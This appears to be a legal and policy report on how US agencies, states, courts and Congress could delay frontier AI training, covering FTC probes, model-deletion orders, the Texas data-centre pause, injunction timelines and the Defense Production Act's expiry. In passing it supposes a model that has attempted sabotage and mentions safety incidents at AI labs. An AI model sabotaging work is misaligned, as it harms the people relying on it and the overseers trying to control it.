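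The current commission has also been reluctant to act on possible misuse. In December 2025 it cancelled a 2024 settlement with Rytr, an AI writing assistant that the agency had accused of helping users write fake product reviews. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) quotes the FTC's view that condemning a technology because someone could misuse it is "inconsistent with the law". *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, predicts that the FTC will demand evidence of consumer harm before it calls an AI product unfair. A forecast that the next model will be dangerous probably wouldn't meet that standard.

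### Making a company delete a model

The FTC's harshest remedy for an AI company is to make it delete a model. In 2021 the agency settled with Everalbum, a photo app that had kept pictures and videos from people who had deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those files and the models and algorithms it had developed from users' uploads. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains that a model is partly a product of its training data, so a company that keeps the model keeps some of the benefit of the data. The FTC had already made a similar demand in its case against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested Facebook users' data.

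A frontier lab might face such an order if it had trained a model on customers' private conversations after promising not to. To replace the model, the lab in the earlier Defense Production Act example would have to repeat its training run, which would take another 145 days. But if it had used the conversations only near the end of training, it could go back to a checkpoint saved before then and lose perhaps a few weeks.

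A deletion order also depends on how the company got its data, not on how dangerous the model is, so a lab could have to delete a harmless model but be allowed to keep a dangerous one. After complying, the lab could train a larger model on data it was allowed to use.

The commission may be losing interest in this remedy too. Commissioner Mark Meador called deletions "the more extreme measures" and said a remedy has to solve the problem, according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*. He also said all options remained open.

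### The investigation of the labs

The FTC began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed the investigation on September 30. It covers Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, an independent research group that both companies had used to analyse safety incidents. On October 14 the agency sent each company a document demand of more than 50 pages. The demand covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*.

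On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By early November it had not announced legal action or a testimony date, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The agency therefore spent months gathering evidence without restricting either company's training or releases. It can ask a federal judge for a preliminary injunction sooner, but it would need evidence that a company was breaking the law or was about to break it.

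FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson thinks companies should answer for the harm their chatbots cause. Infobae reports his claim that logs from the incidents showed AI systems following instructions, not acting on their own. This claim makes it easier to blame the companies but weakens the argument for a slowdown, because if bad instructions caused the incidents, the obvious remedy is to give better ones.

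A settlement over safety practices is probably the most likely result. Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Such changes need not take long, since Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 in less than three weeks in June. But FTC settlements can last 20 years, and a company that breaks one can owe more than $50,000 per violation. A settlement that required outside testing before every release could therefore delay many models by a few weeks each.

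The FTC can also study an industry without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. Under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can make companies answer detailed questions in sworn reports. It gave nine companies 45 days to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay, according to The Legal 500's *FTC's Section 6(b) Orders On Personalized Pricing And Pay* (2026). Similar orders to frontier labs could help officials keep track of training runs, but wouldn't stop the runs.

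### Secrecy laws

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information about nuclear weapons, the production of nuclear material such as enriched uranium, and the use of that material to generate energy. The Act calls this information Restricted Data. Unlike most government secrets, which an official must classify, Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists unless the government declassifies it. The government reads the Act as covering even information that a private researcher works out alone. Anyone who discloses Restricted Data with reason to believe that it will be used to harm the United States faces up to ten years in prison, and the government can ask a court to block a disclosure.

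If a model can work out how to build a nuclear weapon, the government could argue that its weights contain Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act, and that publishing them would therefore be illegal. Bullock and colleagues list the Act as potentially relevant to licensing both the creation and the spread of models, though its main prohibitions concern disclosure.

Those prohibitions could still hinder research. If officials persuaded a court that the weights were Restricted Data, the lab might have to keep them from employees without security clearances. A team would struggle to improve a model that most of its members weren't allowed to examine. But the lab could train another version without the nuclear material, and the restriction wouldn't apply to that version if it couldn't reproduce the secrets. The Act also wouldn't cover a model whose only dangerous skill was hacking.

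The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is even less useful for slowing a lab. It lets the Patent Office show patent applications to defense agencies. If an agency concludes that publishing an invention would harm national security, the Patent Office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts up to a year, and officials can renew it. During a national emergency, it stays in force until six months after the emergency ends. An inventor who deliberately discloses the invention can go to prison for up to two years.

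A lab can avoid a secrecy order by not applying for a patent. Labs often keep their training methods as trade secrets, and the Act doesn't give the Patent Office a way to search for them. Even if a lab did apply, a secrecy order would stop it from disclosing the method but not from using it privately to train models.

Secrecy orders could slow other labs that would otherwise have learned from a published discovery, but they would do little to slow the lab that made it and might help that lab keep its lead. A lab that wanted to publish could object on free speech grounds.

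### The pause in Texas

On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered state regulators and ERCOT, the nonprofit that runs most of the state's power grid, to audit every data centre waiting for a grid connection and to approve no more connections until the audit was complete. Developers had to disclose their finances, ownership, power and water use, and plans to protect nearby communities, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). The required disclosures didn't cover the AI models that companies would train there.

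More than 1,800 projects were seeking 474 gigawatts from the Texas grid, about 90% of it for data centres. The grid's record peak demand was 91 gigawatts, according to Casper (2026), in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*. Developers would never have built much of the capacity they requested, so the governor's pause on data centre connections delayed far less computing power than the 474-gigawatt total suggests. The chairman of the state's utility commission had said in June that much of the demand "will not actually come here".

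The order applied to data centres of every size and type, but only if they needed a new connection to ERCOT's grid. The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that the order probably left out about 50 counties that ERCOT doesn't serve and data centres that ran entirely on their own power. A developer with enough money could therefore install gas turbines and keep building.

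Abbott partly closed this gap on September 21, when he told the state's environmental agency to stop approving permits for data centre projects. Gas turbines need air pollution permits, so this could also stop projects that didn't use the grid. But two watchdog groups reported that within days the agency had mailed preliminary approvals for three gas plants meant to supply data centres, according to *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026). Abbott's office denied that the agency had approved any permits. The agency later said it had suspended the permits and closed its automated filing system.

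Abbott lost re-election on November 3. The agency resumed normal permit reviews on November 16, eight weeks after his letter. It said ERCOT had finished collecting information on how data centres would affect communities, but La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that ERCOT did not plan to deliver its findings until December 10. The first permit after the pause appears to have gone to SpaceX, which develops frontier models, for a $24 billion data centre. The grid pause was a separate order, and Abbott had said it would last until the audit was complete.

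The pause helped the state get information. Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that only 28 of 377 data centre companies had answered an earlier survey on power and water. This time ERCOT got responses for 93% of 465 projects, but the answers were often incomplete. ABC13's *TCEQ resumes data center permits before ordered review is completed* reports that 70% of medium-sized projects couldn't answer questions about their effects on nearby communities.

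### Why existing clusters keep running

A lab that can't connect a new data centre to the grid can still train on its existing clusters, so the delay depends on how much longer its next large training run would take on them.

Suppose a lab's current cluster delivers 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, and the lab plans to open one four times as fast. It wants to use the new cluster for a training run of 2 × 10²⁷ operations, which would take about 145 days there and about 579 days on the current cluster.

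If a state delays the new cluster by 120 days, the lab can start the run on the old one. By the time the new cluster opens, the lab has done about a fifth of the work and needs another 115 days to finish. The model arrives after 235 days instead of 145, a delay of 90 days. A year-long pause would delay the model by about nine months. These figures assume that the lab can move the run between clusters and has no other use for the old one. A training run already under way on the old cluster wouldn't slow down.

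The pause would also have to come just before the new cluster opened. Many projects waiting for a connection are much further from completion, so a short pause might end before the lab had installed its chips.

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, kept growing despite the Texas pause. By September 10, six of its eight buildings were ready, with a capacity of about 618 megawatts. According to Kern, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the last two came online around November 1. Oracle, which operates the site, hasn't confirmed this. If the last two buildings are the same size as the others, the campus grew by a third during the pause.

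Texas can restrict some working data centres in a grid emergency, because a 2025 state law makes new large customers accept being cut off when power is short. Officials would have trouble using the law against a dangerous model when the grid had enough power.

### Why Washington needs the states

State and local officials make most decisions about where companies can build data centres and how those centres get electricity. Federal regulators oversee interstate transmission and wholesale electricity sales, but they have little authority over the Texas grid because it is largely separate from the country's other grids. The Energy Department can give temporary orders to electricity companies in an emergency, but Congress created that power to deal with electricity shortages.

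The president can ask a governor to block a data centre but can't compel the governor to do it, because the Supreme Court has held that the federal government can't order state officials to carry out a federal programme. The federal government could offer states money to cooperate, but the offer would have to compete with the jobs and taxes that data centres bring. Oracle's representatives say Abilene will receive about $30 million a year from the Stargate campus even after a tax break.

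Some states may want to restrict data centres for their own reasons. New York began a year-long halt in July, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*. In Texas, governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised that after taking office on January 19 she will pause data centre projects until legislators pass stricter laws. But opposition in both parties has focused largely on electricity, water and pollution, so a state might lift its restrictions once developers dealt with those problems, even if federal officials still wanted to slow AI development. A lab could also move its next project to a state that wanted it.

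States also have their own consumer protection laws. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, claiming that it had misled users about ChatGPT's safety, particularly for children. They can continue the case whether or not the FTC acts.

### Which could cause the longest delay

The table ranks these tools by how much they could plausibly delay a frontier lab's models. The delays are rough estimates that assume the order survives in court and exclude the time officials would need to prepare it.

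| Rank | Tool | Who controls it | Plausible delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blocking new data centres | State and local officials | Up to about nine months for a year-long halt | Labs can keep using existing clusters or build in another state |
| 2 | Ordering a lab to delete a model | FTC | A few weeks to five months for one model | The lab must have misused data |
| 3 | Requiring safety changes in a settlement | FTC | A few weeks for each release | The lab helps negotiate the terms |
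| 4 | Treating a model as Restricted Data | Federal government | A few weeks, or months if the lab must retrain | Covers only nuclear information |
| 5 | Secrecy order on a patent application | Patent Office and defense agencies | None for the lab that made the invention | The lab can choose not to apply |

Federal officials couldn't rely on the data centre option, because the states control it. A deletion order could cause the longest delay of the federal tools, but officials would first have to find a lab that had misused its training data.

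## How quickly courts could block a slowdown order

A lawsuit over a slowdown order could take years, but a preliminary injunction could let a lab resume training within weeks. Courts have taken between one day and almost four months to first suspend comparable government orders, and in half of those cases the suspension didn't last.

### Who could sue, and who would want to

Federal courts hear a case only if the party suing has standing, meaning a concrete injury that the order caused and that a ruling could fix. A lab that has to stop training clearly has such an injury, but it still has to prove it. In April 2026, the D.C. Circuit reminded Anthropic to support its standing with evidence.

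It's less certain that a lab would sue. Anthropic went to court ten days after Hegseth announced its blacklisting, but never sued over the export-control order that took Fable 5 offline. A lab that welcomed a pause would have even less reason to sue, so someone else would have to challenge the order.

Customers can ask a court to block an order if it takes away a product they already use. Legion LegalTech sued over Fable 5, and American users of WeChat, not its Chinese owner, won the injunction against President Trump's 2020 ban on the app. But a training cap would leave customers with the models they have now. They would have to show that the cap was certain to harm them, which is difficult when the model it would prevent doesn't exist yet.

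Cloud companies and chipmakers have a better claim. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge the EPA's approval of California's car-emission rules because the rules would reduce fuel sales. Nvidia could similarly argue that a cap on training would reduce chip sales. A cloud company would have a weaker case if its contract made the lab pay even for chips the lab didn't use.

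Investors generally can't sue over an injury to their company. They can ask the directors to sue and can sometimes bring a case on the company's behalf, but courts usually respect a board's decision not to sue.

If an order stopped only the leading lab, its rivals would suffer no injury and would probably have no complaint. If the order covered every lab, any one of them could sue, even if all the others supported the slowdown.

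Some statutes limit who can sue and where. A company notified of a section 4713 exclusion has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). The D.C. Circuit docket in Anthropic's case lists investors, technology trade groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google only as friends of the court, so they can submit arguments but can't continue the case if Anthropic settles.

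### Whether any law authorizes the order

A judge would probably first consider whether the government had legal authority to issue the order. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman had seized the steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike that he feared would cut off weapons production. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him that power.

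Judges still rely on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which set out three categories of presidential action:

- **Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication.** The president's power is at its greatest. An export licence requirement for model weights probably belongs here, because the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) covers exports of technology.
- **Congress has neither authorized nor forbidden it.** Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the answer depends on the circumstances. A training cap that cited no statute would belong here at best.
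- **Congress has opposed it.** The president's power is at its lowest. Truman's seizure belonged here because Congress had considered and rejected a similar power in 1947.

A vote in Congress against a training cap could therefore weaken the legal case of a president who later imposed one without Congress. A bill that died in committee would matter much less, since courts are wary of inferring much from Congress's inaction.

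The government would reply by naming a statute. If the statute fit only loosely, the government could also cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Supreme Court let the president suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran although no statute specifically allowed it. The Court relied partly on Congress's long acceptance of similar settlements with foreign governments. Presidents have no comparable history of stopping companies from training AI models.

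A lab also has to frame this claim carefully. Anthropic argued under *Youngstown* that Trump had no authority to tell every agency to stop using Claude. In its August ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against Anthropic on that point, although Anthropic won most of the case. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had mentioned the relevant statutes only in passing. She also cited a 1994 Supreme Court decision holding that a president who exceeds a statute doesn't automatically violate the Constitution. A lab would usually do better to sue the agency that enforces the order and argue that it exceeded its statutory powers.

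The major questions doctrine would strengthen that argument. Judges consider how much an order costs, how politically contentious it is, whether the agency has claimed the power before, and whether the subject is part of the agency's usual work. The doctrine helped defeat a 2021 Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rule that told large employers to require COVID-19 vaccination or weekly tests for their staff. The rule covered about 84 million workers, and the Supreme Court noted that OSHA had never adopted anything like it.

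A six-month cap on every frontier lab would probably count as a major question too. Anthropic's computing contracts alone are worth about $637 billion, and no agency has ever ordered a lab to stop training. A 90-day order covering one model would cost much less, but it would be just as new.

The government could argue that the doctrine doesn't apply to national security, much as Justice Kavanaugh argued about foreign affairs in his tariff dissent. It would have a better chance if it kept the order narrow and relied on a statute whose words covered the restricted activity.

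A judge can decide these questions quickly, mainly by reading the order and the statute. The judge doesn't have to determine how dangerous the model is, which could require weeks of expert testimony and secret evidence.

### Whether officials followed the right procedure

A lab could also argue that officials skipped a required step or gave inadequate reasons. The government's case against Anthropic in California had both problems. Its whole justification was in a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after taking two of the three actions Anthropic challenged.

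The justification then changed during the lawsuit. On March 17, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told the court that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. In his next statement, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from model updates. He had also emailed Anthropic the day after the designation became final, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext.

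An official planning a training cap could avoid these mistakes by collecting the evidence and signing the findings before announcing anything. The government could also argue that it was exempt from the usual procedures under the exemptions for military and foreign affairs or for export controls.

If a training cap's only flaw were procedural, a lab might win in court and still be unable to resume training. A court can send a decision back to the agency for correction and leave it in force in the meantime. Lin noted that the D.C. Circuit had done this in August 2026 with the Pentagon's listing of Hesai as a Chinese military company. She set aside Anthropic's designation completely because it also violated the substance of the statute.

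### Free speech in code and model weights

The main precedents on software as speech come from the 1990s, when the government restricted exports of encryption programs. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program's source code without an export licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), three appeals judges in California ruled 2–1 that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint because it gave officials broad discretion without firm deadlines or adequate review by a judge.

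The full court then withdrew that opinion so that more judges could hear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they decided it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court in Ohio agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It sent the case back to a lower court without striking down the rules. A lab could cite both cases, but neither produced a binding ruling against export licensing.

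Model weights also differ from source code, which programmers can read and learn from. Weights are billions of numbers that matter mostly for what they make a computer do. A researcher who publishes weights might still want to communicate something about how the model works, but the free-speech argument is harder to make for a company that is training a model in private and may never publish it.

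The government would argue that a limit on training operations regulates conduct. The limit would apply whatever the model writes, so officials wouldn't be choosing which ideas people could express. Courts are usually more tolerant of such rules than of rules that target particular ideas. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court deferred to the government's judgment about national security and unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market.

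A lab could respond by citing a 1983 decision that struck down Minnesota's special tax on large amounts of paper and ink. The tax singled out the press, though it didn't mention anyone's opinions. The comparison works only if a court accepts that a lab trains models to speak, as a newspaper buys paper to publish.

Anthropic's successful speech claim in California concerned its chief executive's public criticism of the Pentagon, not code or weights. As evidence of retaliation, Judge Lin cited the timing, Hegseth's attack on Anthropic's "arrogance" and the complaint in the memorandum about the company's hostility "through the press". The D.C. Circuit rejected a similar claim about the section 4713 designation.

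This kind of claim depends heavily on what officials say. It would be unlikely to succeed against a cap that applied to every lab above the same threshold, but an order against one lab would be vulnerable if officials announced it in an angry post about the lab's politics.

### Fair hearings and compensation

The Fifth Amendment generally requires the government to give people notice and a chance to respond before it takes away their liberty or property. Judges weigh what the person would lose, how likely a mistake is without a hearing, and how much a hearing would burden the government.

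Lin thought a hearing could have corrected a basic mistake. The Pentagon claimed in its memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government didn't dispute, that it can't access or alter a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. A lab facing a training cap could make the same kind of argument if the government based the order on a faulty safety test.

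The government usually answers that it couldn't wait. The D.C. Circuit accepted this for the other designation, partly because the Iran war began within days of the dispute. Urgency would also be a plausible reason not to warn a lab about a slowdown order, because a lab with 30 days' notice could rush to finish its training run or publish weights that nobody could take back.

Even if the lab won this claim, the usual remedy would be a hearing, after which officials could issue the same order again.

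The Fifth Amendment also requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. If officials took over a lab's chips to run their own software, the government would owe the lab money. It is less clear whether the government would owe compensation for a rule that only limits what the lab does with its chips. Courts consider how much the rule costs the owner, whether it upsets reasonable investment plans and what kind of restriction it is.

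The government has a useful precedent in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). In 1942, the War Production Board had ordered nonessential gold mines to close, hoping that their workers would move to mines producing metals for the war. When the owners sought compensation, the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed them none, because it hadn't taken possession of the mines or used them. In 2002, the Court also held that a 32-month freeze on building near Lake Tahoe didn't automatically require compensation. A six-month training cap would be much shorter, and the lab could keep using its chips to serve customers.

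Renting a 100,000-chip cluster for 180 days at $2 per chip per hour would cost $864 million. A lab claiming only rent could seek at most that amount, minus whatever it earned from other uses of the cluster. It would normally have to seek the money in a separate court while the cap stayed in force. The gold mine owners waited almost 16 years for a decision, which denied them any compensation.

### How long courts have taken

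The table shows calendar days from each order to the first court ruling that suspended it, and then to the decision or withdrawal that ended the dispute. The Anthropic rows end with the latest major ruling because appeals continue.

| Government action | Date of order | First suspension | Did it last? | Final or latest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure | April 8, 1952 | April 30: 22 days | No, an appeals court put it on hold the same day | Supreme Court ruled against the seizure on June 2: 55 days |
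| WeChat ban | August 6, 2020 | September 19: 44 days | Yes | President Biden revoked the order on June 9, 2021: 307 days |
| TikTok ban | August 6, 2020 | September 27: 52 days | Yes | President Biden revoked the order on June 9, 2021: 307 days |
| Workplace vaccine rule | November 5, 2021 | November 6: 1 day | No, another appeals court lifted it after 41 days | Supreme Court suspended the rule on January 13, 2022: 69 days |
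| IEEPA tariffs | February 1, 2025 | May 28: 116 days | No, an appeals court put it on hold the next day | Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs on February 20, 2026: 384 days |
| Anthropic: government-wide ban, contractor ban and section 3252 | February 27, 2026 | March 26: 27 days | Yes, after a seven-day delay | District court ruled for Anthropic on August 27: 181 days |
| Anthropic: section 4713 | March 3, 2026 | None: D.C. Circuit refused on April 8, after 36 days | Not applicable | D.C. Circuit ruled for the government on September 25: 206 days |

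The tariff row starts with the first orders, against Canada, Mexico and China. The first ruling came 56 days after Trump announced the worldwide tariffs on April 2, 2025. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Learning Resources, Inc., et al., v. Trump* (2026) gives the date of the final decision.

The challengers or the government, not the judge, caused part of each delay. The first successful tariff challengers didn't sue until April 14, and the court ruled 44 days later. For TikTok and WeChat, the Commerce Department took 43 days to say which activities the president's orders banned. A judge suspended the WeChat ban the next day, and another judge suspended the first TikTok ban eight days after that.

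The first suspensions came between 1 and 44 days after each successful group of challengers went to court, with a median of 19 days. Courts can therefore move quickly once they have a specific order and a challenger ready to argue.

### Why some orders stayed in force

Courts moved fastest when an order was about to change people's lives in ways that would be hard to reverse. Judges suspended the vaccine rule and the app bans before their main requirements took effect, which kept things as they were while the cases continued. A lab could make a similar argument against a cap on future training runs, but if a capped run had already stopped, the judge would have to decide whether to let it restart.

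Judges also ask whether the challenger would suffer harm that money couldn't repair later, how a suspension would affect the government, and whether it would serve the public interest. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's section 4713 designation on these grounds, without deciding whether the designation was legal. It accepted that Anthropic would suffer some irreparable harm, because the company had no clear way to recover its losses from the government. But it gave more weight to the military's needs in wartime.

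The government suggested that the review statute gave the court no power to suspend the designation, but the judges didn't need to decide that. If they had accepted this argument, a company could only have waited for the final ruling.

The court sped up the case. It heard arguments on May 19, 41 days after refusing the suspension, but then took another 129 days to rule. A six-month training cap could have expired before that ruling.

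If an appeals court puts a suspension on hold, the slowdown order stays in force. The government kept the steel mills for another 33 days after a judge ordered it to give them up. The Supreme Court ended that case quickly by taking it before the appeals court had ruled and deciding it three weeks after arguments began.

The tariffs lasted another 268 days after the first court ruled against them, even though the Supreme Court again took one of the cases before an appeals court had decided it. The Court ruled 107 days after hearing argument, according to the dates in *The IEEPA Tariffs Decision in the US Supreme Court*. Importers could hope for refunds if they won, but a lab can't get back the months in which its competitors trained better models.

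In Anthropic's California case, Lin delayed her injunction for seven days so that the government could appeal (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*, 2026). The government appealed but didn't ask for an emergency hold, so the injunction took effect. In August, she refused officials' request for another seven-day delay because they had already followed the earlier injunction for five months without showing any harm.

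Using two statutes gave the government another way to keep a restriction in force. After Lin's first ruling, lawyers disagreed about whether it covered the section 4713 designation. Charlie Bullock told Breaking Defense (2026) that if it didn't, Anthropic was in much the same practical position as before. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government had to win only one of the two cases to create risks for Anthropic's customers. Officials could likewise base a slowdown order on both export controls and the Defense Production Act, although neither would stop a domestic training run unless its own legal basis held up.

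### Who benefits from one lab's victory

In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a case about birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that federal judges probably can't issue injunctions to protect people who haven't sued. A judge can still give the challengers complete relief, even if this also benefits others indirectly. Before this decision, a single judge could often block a federal policy nationwide.

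If OpenAI won an injunction against a training cap, Anthropic and Google DeepMind might therefore still have to obey it. They would have a strong reason to file their own cases immediately, since OpenAI could exceed the cap while they couldn't. The decision would give officials less protection against six rich labs than against thousands of small companies that can't afford to sue.

The tariff litigation shows how the new rule works. In August 2025, an appeals court agreed that the tariffs were illegal but told the lower court to reconsider an injunction that covered all importers.

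Labs have two ways around *CASA*. They can bring a class action, in which one challenger represents everyone in a similar position. They can also ask a court to cancel an agency's rule under the Administrative Procedure Act, an option the Supreme Court left open. Cancelling a rule can free everyone it covers. Lin used this option in August to cancel Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic, and also issued an injunction.

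Export controls would make that kind of cancellation harder to get because ECRA exempts most of Commerce's actions from the usual judicial review. Each lab might then need its own injunction.

Officials can also try again after an injunction. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* bound the agencies and people acting with them, but Lin expressly left them free to take any lawful action that had been open to them before the ban. If officials lost a case over a training cap, they could issue a narrower cap or use another statute, and the lab would have to go back to court.

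### A six-month cap on training

Suppose the president uses the Defense Production Act to ban six labs from starting any training run above a certain size for 180 days. The country isn't at war, and one lab challenges the order in court.

Anthropic took 10 days to sue after Hegseth's announcement, and Legion took 11 days after the Fable 5 order. If a lab also takes 10 days to sue and the judge takes the median of 19 days, the first suspension would come on day 29. If the judge took 44 days, as in the tariff case, it would come on day 54. A lab with its papers ready might get a suspension around day 10, perhaps as a temporary restraining order, which lasts only briefly while the judge considers an injunction.

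If a judge is willing to suspend the order at all, a reasonable range for the suspension is therefore day 10 to day 60, with about day 30 most likely. The cases in the table are a small and unusual group, and challengers won at least once in most of them. Still, the Defense Production Act is a weak basis for forbidding training, so a suspension within two months seems more likely than not.

It is much less certain whether a lower court's block on the order would survive an appeal. The government would argue that a later ruling can't make a dangerous model safe again, and the lab would argue that it can't recover lost time. Evidence that the model had actually attempted sabotage would help the government far more than a forecast that it might.

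The next table shows how this would affect a 145-day training run due to start on the day of the order, assuming the lab starts the run as soon as the cap is suspended or expires.

| What the courts do | Days the cap applies | When the run finishes |
|---|---|---|
| A judge suspends it on day 30 and the suspension lasts | 30 | Day 175 |
| The judge adds a seven-day delay | 37 | Day 182 |
| An appeals court keeps the cap in force, and the Supreme Court ends it as quickly as the steel seizure | 63 | Day 208 |
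| An appeals court keeps the cap in force, and the Supreme Court takes as long as it did over tariffs | 180 | Day 325 |
| The judge refuses to suspend it | 180 | Day 325 |

The actual delay could be shorter because the lab could use the time to improve its algorithms and run small experiments. It could also be longer if the lab had released its rented chips to another customer and had to wait to get them back. Some labs might not restart after a preliminary ruling, since an appeals court could stop them again halfway through.

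Commerce restricted Fable 5 for 18 days. Legion sued on day 11, which left the courts only a week to act before the controls ended. At the median pace of 19 days from lawsuit to suspension, a judge would have ruled on about day 30, when the model was already back online.

Legion might have been able to continue its case instead of dropping it. A defendant can't always end a lawsuit by stopping the behaviour that caused it, because the defendant might resume once the case is over. Lutnick had kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement, which would have helped Legion argue that the case should continue.

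Officials could use another short suspension to force a lab to negotiate, and they would have a fair chance of lifting it before a judge ruled. Slowing training this way would be harder, because covering six months would take ten consecutive 18-day orders, and a lab could challenge the whole series as soon as it received the second.

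## How Congress could end a power or create a new one

Unlike courts, Congress can end a lawful slowdown order simply because it disagrees, and it can give officials a power over training that no existing statute clearly provides. The first is easier, because Congress can sometimes end a power without voting.

### Ending an order the president wants to keep

The National Emergencies Act gives Congress a fast track for ending an emergency. A committee has 15 days to send a joint resolution to the floor, the full chamber has three more days to vote, and the other chamber then has the same deadlines, so Congress could pass the resolution within 36 days. But the resolution then goes to the president, like any bill, and a president who has just declared an emergency will probably veto it. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators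 if everyone votes.

President Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border on February 15, 2019. Twenty-seven days later, Congress voted to end it, and he vetoed the resolution the next day. The House voted 248–181 to override the veto, 38 votes short of the required two-thirds. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, but President Biden signed that resolution and had already planned to end the emergency a month later.

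The fast track also depends on House leaders. In March 2025, House Republicans adopted a rule that stopped days from counting toward the deadline for resolutions to end Trump's tariff emergencies, so no member could force a vote.

Ending an emergency would stop a slowdown order that relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) or on section 606(c) of the Communications Act. It wouldn't affect an export-control letter or a Defense Production Act (DPA) order, because neither requires an emergency.

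Congress can restrict any of these powers with a spending limit. It writes into a funding bill that an agency may not use its money for a particular purpose, and the president has to accept the limit or veto the whole bill. According to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), the stopgap law that funds the government until December 11, 2026, uses such a limit to stop the White House budget office from finishing its planned changes to the rules on federal grants. Congress could similarly bar the Commerce Department from spending anything to enforce a licence requirement on a lab's model.

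A ban on funding enforcement would leave the requirement itself in place. Since 2014, Congress has barred the Justice Department from spending money to interfere with state medical marijuana laws. A federal appeals court used this limit to stop some prosecutions in 2016, but warned that prosecutors could still charge the same people later if Congress restored the funding. A lab's executives would face the same risk if they ignored an export-control order during a funding ban.

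Congress can also change the law through the annual National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy and usually passes in December. Presidents are reluctant to veto it. When Trump vetoed it on December 23, 2020, Congress overrode the veto nine days later, by 322–87 in the House and 81–13 in the Senate. An amendment to this act could repeal or narrow any slowdown power, but its supporters might have to wait most of a year for the next act.

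If a power has an expiration date, Congress can end it by not renewing it. Either chamber can block the renewal, and the president has no bill to veto. Of the main statutes that officials might use to slow a lab, only the DPA expires unless Congress renews it.

| Method | What it could stop | Support needed if the president objects | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint resolution ending an emergency | IEEPA and section 606(c) orders | Two-thirds of both chambers | About a month, plus time for a veto and override |
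| Spending limit | Enforcement of any order | Two-thirds, unless he accepts it to get the funding | Next funding deadline |
| Defense authorization amendment | Any statutory power | Two-thirds, unless he accepts it to get the rest of the bill | Usually once a year, in December |
| Letting a power expire | Most DPA powers | A majority in one chamber, or leaders who don't hold a vote | The sunset date |

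### When the Defense Production Act expires

Most of the DPA expires on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it again. Congress set that date in the same stopgap law, which Trump signed on September 2. The text published in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026) replaces the previous expiration date of September 30. By mid-November, Congress hadn't passed a longer renewal.

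The Defense Production Act lapsed on September 30, 2025. In November Congress extended it to January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). In December Congress extended it again, to September 2026, through the defense authorization act. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and one other lapse in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991.

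That earlier lapse lasted through the whole Gulf War, and President George H.W. Bush used other statutes, including the military draft law, to give the armed forces' orders priority. A president could presumably do the same for a military purchase of computing time, but those statutes wouldn't replace the DPA's broader power to allocate materials and facilities.

The Congressional Research Service lists four sections of the U.S. Code that don't expire with the rest:

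- **Section 4514** stops the president from using the act to control wages or prices without approval from Congress.
- **Section 4557** protects companies from liability for following DPA orders.
- **Section 4558** lets competitors make voluntary agreements with protection from antitrust law.
- **Section 4565** lets the government review foreign investments.

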